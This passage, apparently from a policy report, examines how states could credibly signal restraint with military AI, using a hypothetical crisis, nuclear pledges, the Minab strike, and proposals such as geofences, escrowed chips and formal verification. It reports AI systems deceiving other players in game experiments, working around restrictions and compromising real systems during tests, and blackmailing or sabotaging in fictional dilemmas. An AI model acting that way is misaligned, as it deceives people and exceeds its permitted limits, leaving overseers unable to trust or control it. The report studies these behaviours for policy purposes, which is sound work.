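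Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, five players wrote a private plan, announced a move, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never acted against its announcement in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort by any player, but it did so 61.9 percent of the time in a game where one player had to make a sacrifice for the rest. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3 to 96.7 percent across games. A game's payoffs therefore predicted honesty much better than which model was playing.

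Some broken announcements left every player better off. When the players were splitting a restaurant bill, for example, Llama 4 Maverick almost always announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Models also differed in whether they treated other players' announcements as commitments or as empty talk, and when the two kinds played together, one side earned more throughout the game. An assurance that worked on one observer's model could therefore fail on another's.

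In the games with the most broken announcements, over 90 percent of the breaches were already in the private plan. The instructions had asked each player to plan an announcement and an action separately, which may explain the appearance of premeditated deception. Payne's instructions did the same, and also required each model to explain how its action related to its forecast, so Payne's description of the deception as spontaneous is doubtful.

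### A simulated leader and a deployed weapon

The models in these games could lose only what the scoring took away, unlike a government that breaks a vow. In Payne's games, the same model gave the signal and chose the action, so no leader delegated anything. Suvia's government, by contrast, sends the message while the battery's software decides whether to fire, and that software may sort radar tracks without producing any text.

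The results may be more relevant to models that advise people than to models that control weapons. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne thinks nobody is giving chatbots control of nuclear missiles, but that they already help shape human strategists' discussions. If Orland's commanders asked a model whether to believe the hotline message, its tendency to treat accidents as deliberate could affect their decision. They would have to test the version they used, since newer models have replaced the ones in Payne's tournament and may behave differently.

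### A direct test of restraint

Researchers could build a better test from the island crisis. They would secretly make the sender restrained or aggressive by changing what it gained from a surprise attack, and would tell the observer only the odds of each type. After the sender gave its signal, the observer would estimate the chance of an attack and either strike or wait. If it faced the same losses as Orland, it should wait whenever its estimate was below 40 percent.

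In some games the sender would make the final decision itself. In others it would choose a firing rule at the start, and a separate program would apply the rule with no further input from the sender. The observer might see nothing, a bare promise, a promise with a penalty for breaking it, an inspection report with a known error rate, or the rule itself. Comparing these versions would separate the effect of delegation from the effect of opacity. The program would occasionally misfire, and any sender could blame an attack on a misfire, truthfully or not.

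The instructions should not urge either side to win or suggest that signals and actions might differ. Researchers would also need to vary the wording, swap the models between roles and have people play the observer in some games. They would mainly measure how often a sender attacked after promising restraint, and how much the promise changed the observer's estimate, separately for restrained and aggressive senders. By the usual statistical standards, showing that one kind of signal cut broken promises from 10 to 5 percent would take about 435 promises of each kind.

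## Declarations and deployments since 2022

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of their most dangerous weapons. Such a promise is more credible if an adversary would notice a breach, if a breach would hurt the government that made the promise, and if the promise limits the machine itself and not only its owner. By these criteria, most of the promises made since 2022 are weak.

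### Human control of nuclear weapons

In June 2022, Britain's defense ministry promised "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons. In a paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for the president's decisions to start and stop using nuclear weapons.

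China made a narrower statement on November 16, 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, a State Department official, had urged China and Russia that May to match the Western pledge. Russia is not known to have made an equivalent statement.

Russia's silence does not mean that it has handed the decision to a machine. Even Perimeter left the final step to an officer in a bunker, so a general pledge of human control would not rule out a system like it. The British wording is stricter because it specifies political control, which an officer acting after the political leaders are dead would hardly be exercising.

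The Western pledge covers both the information leaders receive and the decision they make, while the Lima statement covers only the decision. If warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president with eight minutes to respond orders a launch, nobody has broken the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. Under the Western pledge, a person should also have been involved in assessing the warning, as Petrov was in 1983.

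An adversary could not tell whether any of these governments had kept its word, because the relevant software runs in command bunkers and warning centers and none of the statements provided for inspections. The penalties for a breach are also small. Every American president from Clinton to Biden issued his own posture review, so a new administration can drop an old promise by writing a new document. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on military AI that included the sentence on nuclear weapons, but it left the sentence out of the version it released that November.

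Congress made the American policy somewhat harder to abandon. The defense authorization act it passed in December 2024 declares that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for violating it.

The pledges may still be believable, for the reason that emerged from Katz's work on secret contracts. Leaders rarely want to give up their power over nuclear weapons, so an adversary can expect them to keep human control whether or not they promise to. Such a pledge can ease the fear that a machine will start a war by itself, but not the fear that a leader will start one, because a president with perfect control over every missile can still order a first strike.

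### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, is the main American policy on conventional weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Its best-known requirement, that people exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force, leaves much room for interpretation, but other parts are more specific. Designers must build a weapon to operate within the time and area its commander intends, and to stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it can't. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them.

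The directive therefore applies to the automated system itself, which none of the nuclear statements does. It also exempts supervised systems from the senior review if they defend a staffed base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, a distinction that would matter to Orland. Under the same rules, Suvian batteries that could only shoot down incoming missiles would not need the review, but they would need it if they could also fire at the bases that launched those missiles.

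Orland would have trouble using this distinction. The directive is public, but a foreign government can't normally see which weapons have gone through review, what the tests found or what limits the reviewers set. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need, which is most likely to arise in a crisis. An American official who broke the rules might lose his job, but the Pentagon wouldn't have to explain the violation to any foreign government.

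The rules also depend on definitions that are still disputed. In July, Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. If two governments use the term differently, one can sincerely deny having an autonomous weapon even though the other is sure it has seen one.

The United States has been adopting military AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. In June, President Trump directed the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new command to unite the Pentagon's drone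 efforts. The target date in a November 30 memo for having the command operating is October 1, 2027.

Foreign governments can see a new command, its budget and eventually its drones much more easily than the limits on the drones' software. Even if those limits were strict, other governments would mostly see evidence of growing capability and would have to take the restraint on trust.

### The decision in Geneva

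An international agreement could in principle make such limits more uniform and attach greater consequences to breaking them. The most likely forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. In October 2026 Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed that its members negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and complete a draft by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw broad political support for controls and noted that 163 countries had just voted for a UN resolution on the subject. A group of seven countries wanted a draft in 2027.

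The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. On November 21 its 128 members settled for a weaker plan than Schialer's proposal, under which a group of government experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and the members will then decide whether to make it legally binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

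The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. There will be no rule to comply with until the drafting ends.

An observer can infer little about Russia's intentions from its argument. A state might dislike new restrictions whether it planned to use autonomous weapons only in self-defense or in a surprise attack. The American preference for voluntary norms is equally hard to interpret.

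A binding agreement might also leave Orland's problem unsolved. Much of the campaign for new rules concerns civilians and human control over the use of force, while Orland fears an attack on its missiles, which are an obvious military target. Suvia's batteries could identify those missiles perfectly, spare every civilian and still start the war. To reassure Orland, a rule would have to restrict when a system may fire first, and Orland would need some way to check compliance.

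### Costly signals for AI

*Decoding Intentions*, published in 2023 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was the first policy report devoted to costly signals in AI. It describes how governments and companies might reveal their intentions about AI and judge those of others. Its three case studies cover military AI and autonomy, democratic governments' commitments to human rights in AI, and companies' decisions about releasing language models.

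The CSET report applies Quek's four mechanisms to AI. The table lists the report's examples, with a judgment in the last column of how well each would show restraint. These judgments follow from Patell and Guest's results and are not CSET's.

| Mechanism | Examples from CSET | Would it show restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public policy statements; commitments to test AI models | Only if breaking the commitment costs more than an attack would gain |
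| Sunk costs | Licensing rules; large test facilities | Probably not, since an aggressive state also wants weapons that work |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centers | The expense shows little, but the checks themselves could reveal something |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models; different design principles | Perhaps, if the state recovers the cost only by holding back |

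CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it fails to follow through. This definition fits tying hands but not building a test facility, which costs the same whether or not its owner keeps a promise. The difference matters a great deal when a government wants to show that it will not attack, though little when it wants to show that it takes safety seriously.

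A test facility might also help by letting Suvia test its batteries thoroughly, which could lower the risk of an accidental launch. Orland would benefit from this even if Suvia's spending revealed nothing about its intentions, but Orland would feel safer only if it learned about the results.

CSET also warns that transparency can conflict with security, and that a government's signals may contradict each other or those of its companies. It recommends that policymakers practice costly signals in tabletop exercises and discuss their assumptions with both competitors and allies. Patell and Guest have since extended the analysis with their model, but the public record of governments consists mostly of further statements, such as the one in Lima. These belong in the first row of the table and carry a small penalty at best.

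### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and other counts go as high as 175. The strike shows how hard it can be to find out whether a person, a database or a program caused a particular act, even for people with far better access than Orland would have. It is not direct evidence about promises not to attack, because the war had already begun.

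American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that operators had very little time to review each target.

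The press accounts point to several causes:

- Old data. The school stood at a site that had changed, and the military had not adequately updated its records, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.
- People who ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials skipped repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.
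- Too much trust in software. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a factor, alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

The last of these comes from IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), whose headline mentions only one of the three factors in the review.

All of these accounts could be true at once. If officials had updated the record, the software would have had better data. If they had heeded the warnings, they might have caught the mistake despite the bad data. If they had trusted the system less or had more staff, someone might have checked without a warning. Each failure may have been necessary for the strike, so it may have no single cause. Officials appear both to have relied too much on software and to have ignored its alerts, but the public accounts don't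 establish whether the same program was involved in both failures.

The companies have not been able to settle the matter either. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir denied there was any evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. It also reported that investigators had examined whether any AI model was to blame. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in the strike.

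Amodei's answer about the final decision closely resembles the Lima statement. A person may well have approved the Minab strike, as both would require, but using information that was years out of date. The 2022 pledge on nuclear weapons at least mentions the information behind a decision, and most of the reported failures at Minab involved such information.

The American government has been slow to explain the strike. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described preliminary findings, reached within two weeks, that the United States was responsible, although President Trump had claimed otherwise. In July the Associated Press (2026) cited an American official saying that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said that an outside general submitted a first report in April and that Central Command, which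 runs American operations in the region, had held on to it. O'Connor found that the Pentagon still had not released its findings as of November 26, nearly nine months after the strike.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command responded to the Minab strike by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to check its intelligence. This may make a similar strike less likely, but a foreign government can see only that a military that struck a school while relying on AI now uses more of it. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in November that the United States and Israel had used AI as "an instrument of aggression and conflict escalation".

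Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the choice between a human and a machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Checking would also help reassure an adversary, provided the adversary learned the findings. After Minab, American officials reportedly knew the main facts within days, but months later Iran still had no official finding to examine.

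### When the owner finds out late

At Minab, people chose the targets with a machine's help. In other incidents in 2026, an AI system acted in ways its owner had not intended, and the owner had records to examine. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

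In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

Other models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm had become more likely but still took offensive actions.

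Anthropic judged these actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. The company also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a military system may have such instructions. It may also move between exercises and real operations, and Orland would be in the same danger if a Suvian battery mistook a real alert for a drill.

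These were language models working on websites, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a weapon would misbehave. They do show that a developer can sincerely intend its system to stay within limits, and write those limits down, without getting the behavior it wants. Anthropic also had advantages that a government in a crisis would lack: time, access to the records, and no adversary preparing to attack.

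Suppose that during the six hours Orland has, a Suvian program breaks into Orland's radar network without the Suvian government's knowledge. Orland asks about it over the hotline, and Suvia truthfully replies that it ordered nothing and knows of no intrusion. Orland has evidence of the intrusion in its own logs, so it concludes that Suvia is lying. An honest government could therefore damage its credibility more by answering than by saying nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents, but a government can only report an accident it has discovered.

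The speed of discovery also affects how credible an admission is. Suppose Orland thinks the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or the start of an attack. An honest Suvia would discover and admit an accident within six hours 90 percent of the time, while an aggressive Suvia would falsely claim an accident half the time. An admission lowers Orland's estimate of an attack from 50 percent to 36 percent, just below its threshold of 40 percent, so Orland waits.

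If honest governments discovered only 10 percent of such accidents in time, the same admission would raise the estimate to 83 percent, because few honest governments would know enough to confess so soon. A prompt confession would probably come from a government that had planned the intrusion.

Faster discovery would not be enough by itself. If an aggressive Suvia always claimed an accident, an admission would leave Orland's estimate at 53 percent even with the better detection rate, and Orland would strike. An honest Suvia would have to support its admission with records that an aggressive government could not easily fake and that Orland could check before the six hours ran out.

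## Constraints designed to be recognized by an adversary

Most official promises since 2022 are about how people should use machines. A government could instead build a limit into the weapon, or hand over something valuable that it would lose by attacking. Patell and Guest describe several such proposals but warn that some need technology that does not exist yet. Suvia could try simpler versions, but Orland would have to recognize each limit and expect it to hold in a crisis.

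### Rules written into a model

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants an AI model to behave, and the developer trains the model to follow it. In January 2026 Anthropic published an 84-page specification for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford (2026), the constitution includes "hard constraints", which are actions Claude should not take.

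Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to do in the UN Charter. A Suvian model with this rule would refuse to help plan an attack on Orland, even if a general asked. To be reassured, Orland would have to believe that Suvia trained its military model on the published rule, that the training worked, and that nobody has changed the model since.

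It is uncertain whether such training works in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI resisted, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

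Training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked even better, lowering the rate to about 1 percent, although the AI in the training examples faced no temptation itself. That model also did best on a broader audit, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior elsewhere. So values can carry over to new situations. But Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI another name, which is a bad sign for an army that buys a model and renames it.

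OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging result in March 2026. The company trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices and another on documents about AIs that make bad ones. The copies differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in conversations and vanished when the models carried out tasks on their own, as a battery controller would. OpenAI used a single collection of documents and left out its usual safety training, so this does not contradict Kutasov and colleagues. However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

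None of these tests involved a military standoff, so Orland can't use them to estimate how often a sovereignty rule would fail in one. The rule would also be ambiguous in this dispute because both countries claim the island. A model could interpret the rule as requiring it to defend Suvian territory by attacking the Orlandish forces around the island.

A government can also get rid of a rule it dislikes. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and did not want the military to use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A Pentagon memo of January 2026 then required all contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts, and the company lost its challenge in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting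 of Anthropic*, 2026). A foreign government could reasonably conclude that a supplier's specification does not bind the state that buys the model.

Suvia could make its rule harder to drop by changing it only through a public process and auditing every version that lacks it. But anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. The model might also help build a successor without the rule. Patell and Guest consider a model that would refuse to help build such a successor, but they warn that this could make a mistake permanent.

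### Geofences and range limits

A geofence is a rule that disarms a weapon outside a permitted area. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace even if its target were well within range. A range limit also restricts where a weapon can go, but through hardware, such as a smaller fuel tank.

A geofenced weapon has to determine its coordinates, and two governments can agree on a line and watch a test flight cross it. A weapon that may fire only in self-defense has to determine whether it has been attacked, which means working out what happened, who did it and perhaps whether it was deliberate. Orland's own commanders can't yet tell whether their missing patrol plane was attacked.

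A geofence still works only if the drones receive accurate coordinates. Suvia could feed its drones a false position, and so could a third country that wanted a war. Other navigation methods, such as comparing the ground below with a stored map, would make this harder. Suvia could also delete the geofence with a software update, while fitting a larger fuel tank would take time.

Range limits can cause disputes too. A 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Russia later insisted that one of its missiles could fly only 480 kilometers, the United States said it could fly much farther, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Even an undisputed limit might be useless across a narrow strait, because a short-range missile could reach Orland's bases.

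### Weapons that fire only after an attack

An active shield is a weapon that stays locked until its sensors detect an attack on its owner. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in 1986. If the shield worked perfectly, Suvia could use it to defend itself but not to strike first.

Much depends on the arming condition, the evidence that unlocks the weapon. If the Suvian batteries unlock when radar shows incoming missiles, they can fire before the missiles land, but a radar error could also unlock them. If they wait for explosions on Suvian soil, as Perimeter did, a false alarm is less likely to unlock them, but Orland's first salvo might destroy them.

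Either side could try to deceive the shield. Suvia could stage an attack on itself to unlock its weapons. In August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Hitler used such incidents to justify invading Poland. Orland could jam the sensors so that the batteries stayed locked during a real attack. This makes the arming condition hard to negotiate, because each government has a reason to propose one that it secretly knows how to fake.

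The shield must also cover enough of the arsenal. Suppose Orland has 50 missiles and Suvia would need to fire two at each, or 100 in total, to be sure of destroying them all. If Suvia has 300 missiles and turns half of them into active shields, the other 150 are still enough for a surprise attack. Suvia would have to convert more than 200, about two-thirds of its arsenal, to leave itself too few. Orland would also need to know that Suvia was not building unlocked replacements.

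But the guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. Patell and Guest point out that a shield could still help if it made a defensive strike likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail.

### Chips as a deposit

With escrow, Suvia would give assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. This is the deposit in Patell and Guest's signaling model. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government might be politically impossible. It could also lose its effect if Suvia became much richer, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time or using something that technology can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts.

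Deciding when to return the deposit is also hard. If Suvia got it back after five years, an aggressive government could wait five years and then attack. The delay might still be useful if Orland could catch up militarily in the meantime. Alternatively, Suvia could leave the assets in escrow indefinitely but keep using them. Patell and Guest propose housing AI chips in a country over which the sender has little control. The sender could run its models on the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the sender attacked.

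Orland would have to believe that the host would act against Suvia if Suvia broke its promise, and Suvia would have to believe that the host would otherwise leave it alone. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* warns that a country relying on another's AI is vulnerable to a "soft kill switch". The controlling state could slow the service or quietly make it less accurate, and the provider could plausibly deny it. A host could do the same to Suvia during a crisis, even if Suvia had kept its promise.

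An aggressive Suvia might also take the chips back by force. If the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, Suvia would have to strike Orland and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking Orland alone. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so Suvia would have to keep replacing them to maintain the deposit's value.

### Automatic punishment

Suvia could do without the host by installing a mechanism that damages Suvia's own assets if it strikes first. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. For example, a switch might cut the power to Suvia's military data centers if sensors detected a Suvian first strike. The two governments could negotiate whether the mechanism would destroy the assets or lock them temporarily, and how long a lock would last.

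Like any penalty, this can deter a government but cannot stop a malfunctioning battery from firing, and it takes effect only after Orland has been hit. Suvia could also build new data centers without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that detecting such a project could trigger the punishment, though this would be even harder to engineer.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers a partial precedent. Under a UN resolution, any participant could notify the Security Council that another was seriously breaking the deal. UN sanctions would then return, or "snap back", unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends could not block the sanctions.

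The snapback was automatic, but governments still disagreed about who could invoke it and whether to obey the result. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, but most Council members refused to recognize the attempt because the United States had left the deal two years earlier. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China called the move unlawful.

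The 30 days also gave diplomats a chance to stop the process, but a switch meant to stop a war would have to act much sooner. If Suvia could override the switch, an aggressive government would do so. If it couldn't, a false alarm might disable its forces in the middle of a crisis, which would give Orland a reason to cause false alarms.

Orland would have to hide a real attack to trick an active shield, but fake a Suvian attack to trick the switch. Patell and Guest expect hiding to be easier in many cases, because jamming a message takes less skill than forging one that passes a security check. With radar or earthquake sensors, though, it may be easier to create a false signal than to suppress every trace of a real one.

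### Consent and second keys

Suvia could leave the weapon as it is and require more people to agree before anyone uses it. A law requiring a parliamentary vote before a first strike would be easier for Orland to observe than a line of code. It would also give lawmakers a chance to object, and a leader who ignored them would probably suffer politically.

The American experience shows how governments can get around such laws. The War Powers Resolution requires presidents to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. Government lawyers argued that the strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill would have required consultation about operations "involving members of the armed forces" that were expected to last more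 than a week. Patell and Guest note that an automated first strike might involve no soldiers and last much less than a week.

The law would also have to cover delegation itself. If Suvia's parliament had to approve a first strike but not the switch to automatic mode, a minister could turn the system on without a vote and let it start the war. Requiring parliament's consent to change modes or remove a geofence would prevent this. Suvia would probably still insist on an exception for self-defense, and a government planning an attack could claim to be using it.

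A two-person rule requires two authorized people to act together, for example by turning separate keys. This makes it harder for a rogue officer or someone with a stolen password to start a war, but a government can still order both people to comply. Permissive action links, the code locks on American nuclear weapons, likewise block unauthorized use by individuals but do not restrain the state that holds the codes.

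The second key restrains a government more if an outsider holds it. From 1959 to 1963, launching an American Thor missile based in Britain required both a British and an American officer. Suvia could give a neutral country's officer one of the keys needed to remove a geofence. But that officer might refuse to remove it even after Orland had attacked.

New rules may also alarm the people they are meant to reassure. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons or tightened oversight of secret weapons programs, rivals might conclude that a powerful new weapon was coming.

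### A geofenced drone force

Suppose Suvia has 200 armed drones patrolling a strait 60 kilometers wide. Their missiles have a range of 8 kilometers. Suvia announces a geofence 15 kilometers on its own side of the midline, beyond which a drone can't release its missiles. A missile fired from the geofence would fall at least 7 kilometers short of the midline, which leaves some room for navigation errors.

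Orland thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Suvia's government is planning an attack. If it isn't, Orland thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the drones will attack the mainland by mistake. The total chance of an attack is 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.20), or 44 percent, and Orland strikes because this is above its threshold of 40 percent.

Suppose Orland expects the geofence to prevent three-quarters of those mistakes. The total chance of an attack falls to 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.05), or 33.5 percent, and Orland waits. Orland would still wait if the geofence only reduced the chance of a mistake from 20 to 14 percent. But if Orland thought a deliberate attack was 45 percent likely, it would not wait even if the geofence were perfect, because Suvia could attack with its other weapons.

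| What Orland fears | What the geofence does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A drone strays toward Orland and fires at a base | Blocks the shot | The drone may have the wrong coordinates |
| A drone mistakes a patrol plane for an attacker | Protects planes well away from the Suvian coast | A plane that strays close to the coast is still in danger |
| Suvia orders the drones to attack Orland's missiles | Blocks the attack while the geofence is on | Suvia may delete it or use unfenced drones |
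| Suvia attacks with its coastal batteries | Nothing | The drones could even help by tracking targets |
| Suvia seizes the island | Keeps armed drones away if the island lies beyond the line | Suvia could still send ships and soldiers |

The geofence mainly reassures Orland about accidents involving one kind of weapon. That could prevent a war if worry about those accidents had pushed Orland over its threshold. Suvia would do better to install the geofence before the crisis, since Orland might mistake a sudden software update during an alert for preparation to attack.

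### Weaker deterrence and further demands

One objection to such constraints is that they make a state easier to attack. In the original numbers, Orland loses 40 if it strikes first and 100 if Suvia does. Suppose 10 of those 40 units come from Suvia's drones hitting back at Orland's bases. If the geofence stays on after Orland attacks, the drones can't hit back, so Orland loses only 30 by striking first. Its threshold for striking drops from 40 to 30 percent. Orland still puts the chance of a Suvian attack at 33.5 percent, so the geofence fails to prevent the strike.

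This is Pauly's assurance dilemma in reverse, since a stronger assurance has weakened the threat. Suvia could avoid the problem by keeping other weapons that are good for retaliation but bad for a surprise attack. The first American submarine-launched missiles, for example, were hard to find and could destroy cities, but were too inaccurate to be much use against hardened missile silos. If similar weapons meant that Orland would still lose 40 by striking first, Orland would wait. Suvia could also have the geofence switch off after an attack, but then the drones would have to determine whether one had occurred.

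Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the state that shows it, because even a war it expected to win would be extremely damaging. This is their reply to critics who would object to any concession to an adversary. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

Another worry is that once Suvia has shown it can bind itself, Orland will ask for more. It might want the line moved back another 10 kilometers, then a deposit of chips, then the fishing grounds. To reduce this danger, Patell and Guest recommend developing commitments that are useful for meeting reasonable demands, such as respecting sovereignty, but not for meeting others.

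Suvia could ask whether meeting each new demand would make an attack on Orland less likely. Giving up the fishing grounds would not, so Suvia could refuse without casting doubt on its restraint. It could also make any further limit temporary and require Orland to accept a matching one, such as a geofence for its own drones. A demand to keep all armed drones away from the island would be the hardest to judge. Agreeing would make an accidental clash less likely, but if only Suvia agreed, Orland could take the island more easily.

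## What outsiders can verify about an AI system

Orland would wait if it believed that the Suvian geofence would prevent three-quarters of accidental attacks, but so far it has only Suvia's word that the geofence exists. The statement "our drones are restrained" combines four claims, and Orland would need different evidence for each:

1. The system that Suvia shows to inspectors contains the constraint.
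2. That system will behave as the constraint requires, even in a crisis.
3. The systems in the field match the inspected one, and nobody has altered them since.
4. Suvia has no unconstrained system elsewhere that could do the same harm.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way for agreements on large AI models. It points out that a set of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the violation it is least likely to be caught committing.

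Suppose Orland thinks the first claim is 95 percent likely to be true, the second 90 percent, the third 95 percent and the fourth 60 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is 49 percent. Perfect proof of the first claim would raise this chance only to 51 percent. If a better search for hidden systems raised the fourth claim's likelihood to 80 percent, the chance that all four are true would be 65 percent.

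### Does the system contain the constraint?

Suvia could write the constraint by hand as a lock, or train it into a neural network. The lock is much easier to check. Suppose a neural network flies each drone, and the lock is a short program between the network and the missile release. The program reads the drone's position and passes on an order to fire only if the drone is on the permitted side of the line.

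Inspectors could simply read such a program. They could also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input:

1. The two governments write down the property, for example that the program never sends a release signal while the position reading is beyond the line.
2. Engineers describe the drone's processor in mathematical terms.
3. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program always has the property when it runs on that processor.
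4. Each government confirms every step of the proof with its own checking software.

Orland would not have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a false step would fail the check. It would not have to see the neural network either. It would learn little from the lock's program except the position of the line, which Suvia has already announced.

Formal verification used to be too slow for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. This would matter to Orland because a malicious compiler, the program that translates readable code into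 those instructions, could add behavior that doesn't appear in the readable code.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 specified entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A lock could have all these properties and still open at the wrong time, so Suvia would need a separate proof about the geofence.

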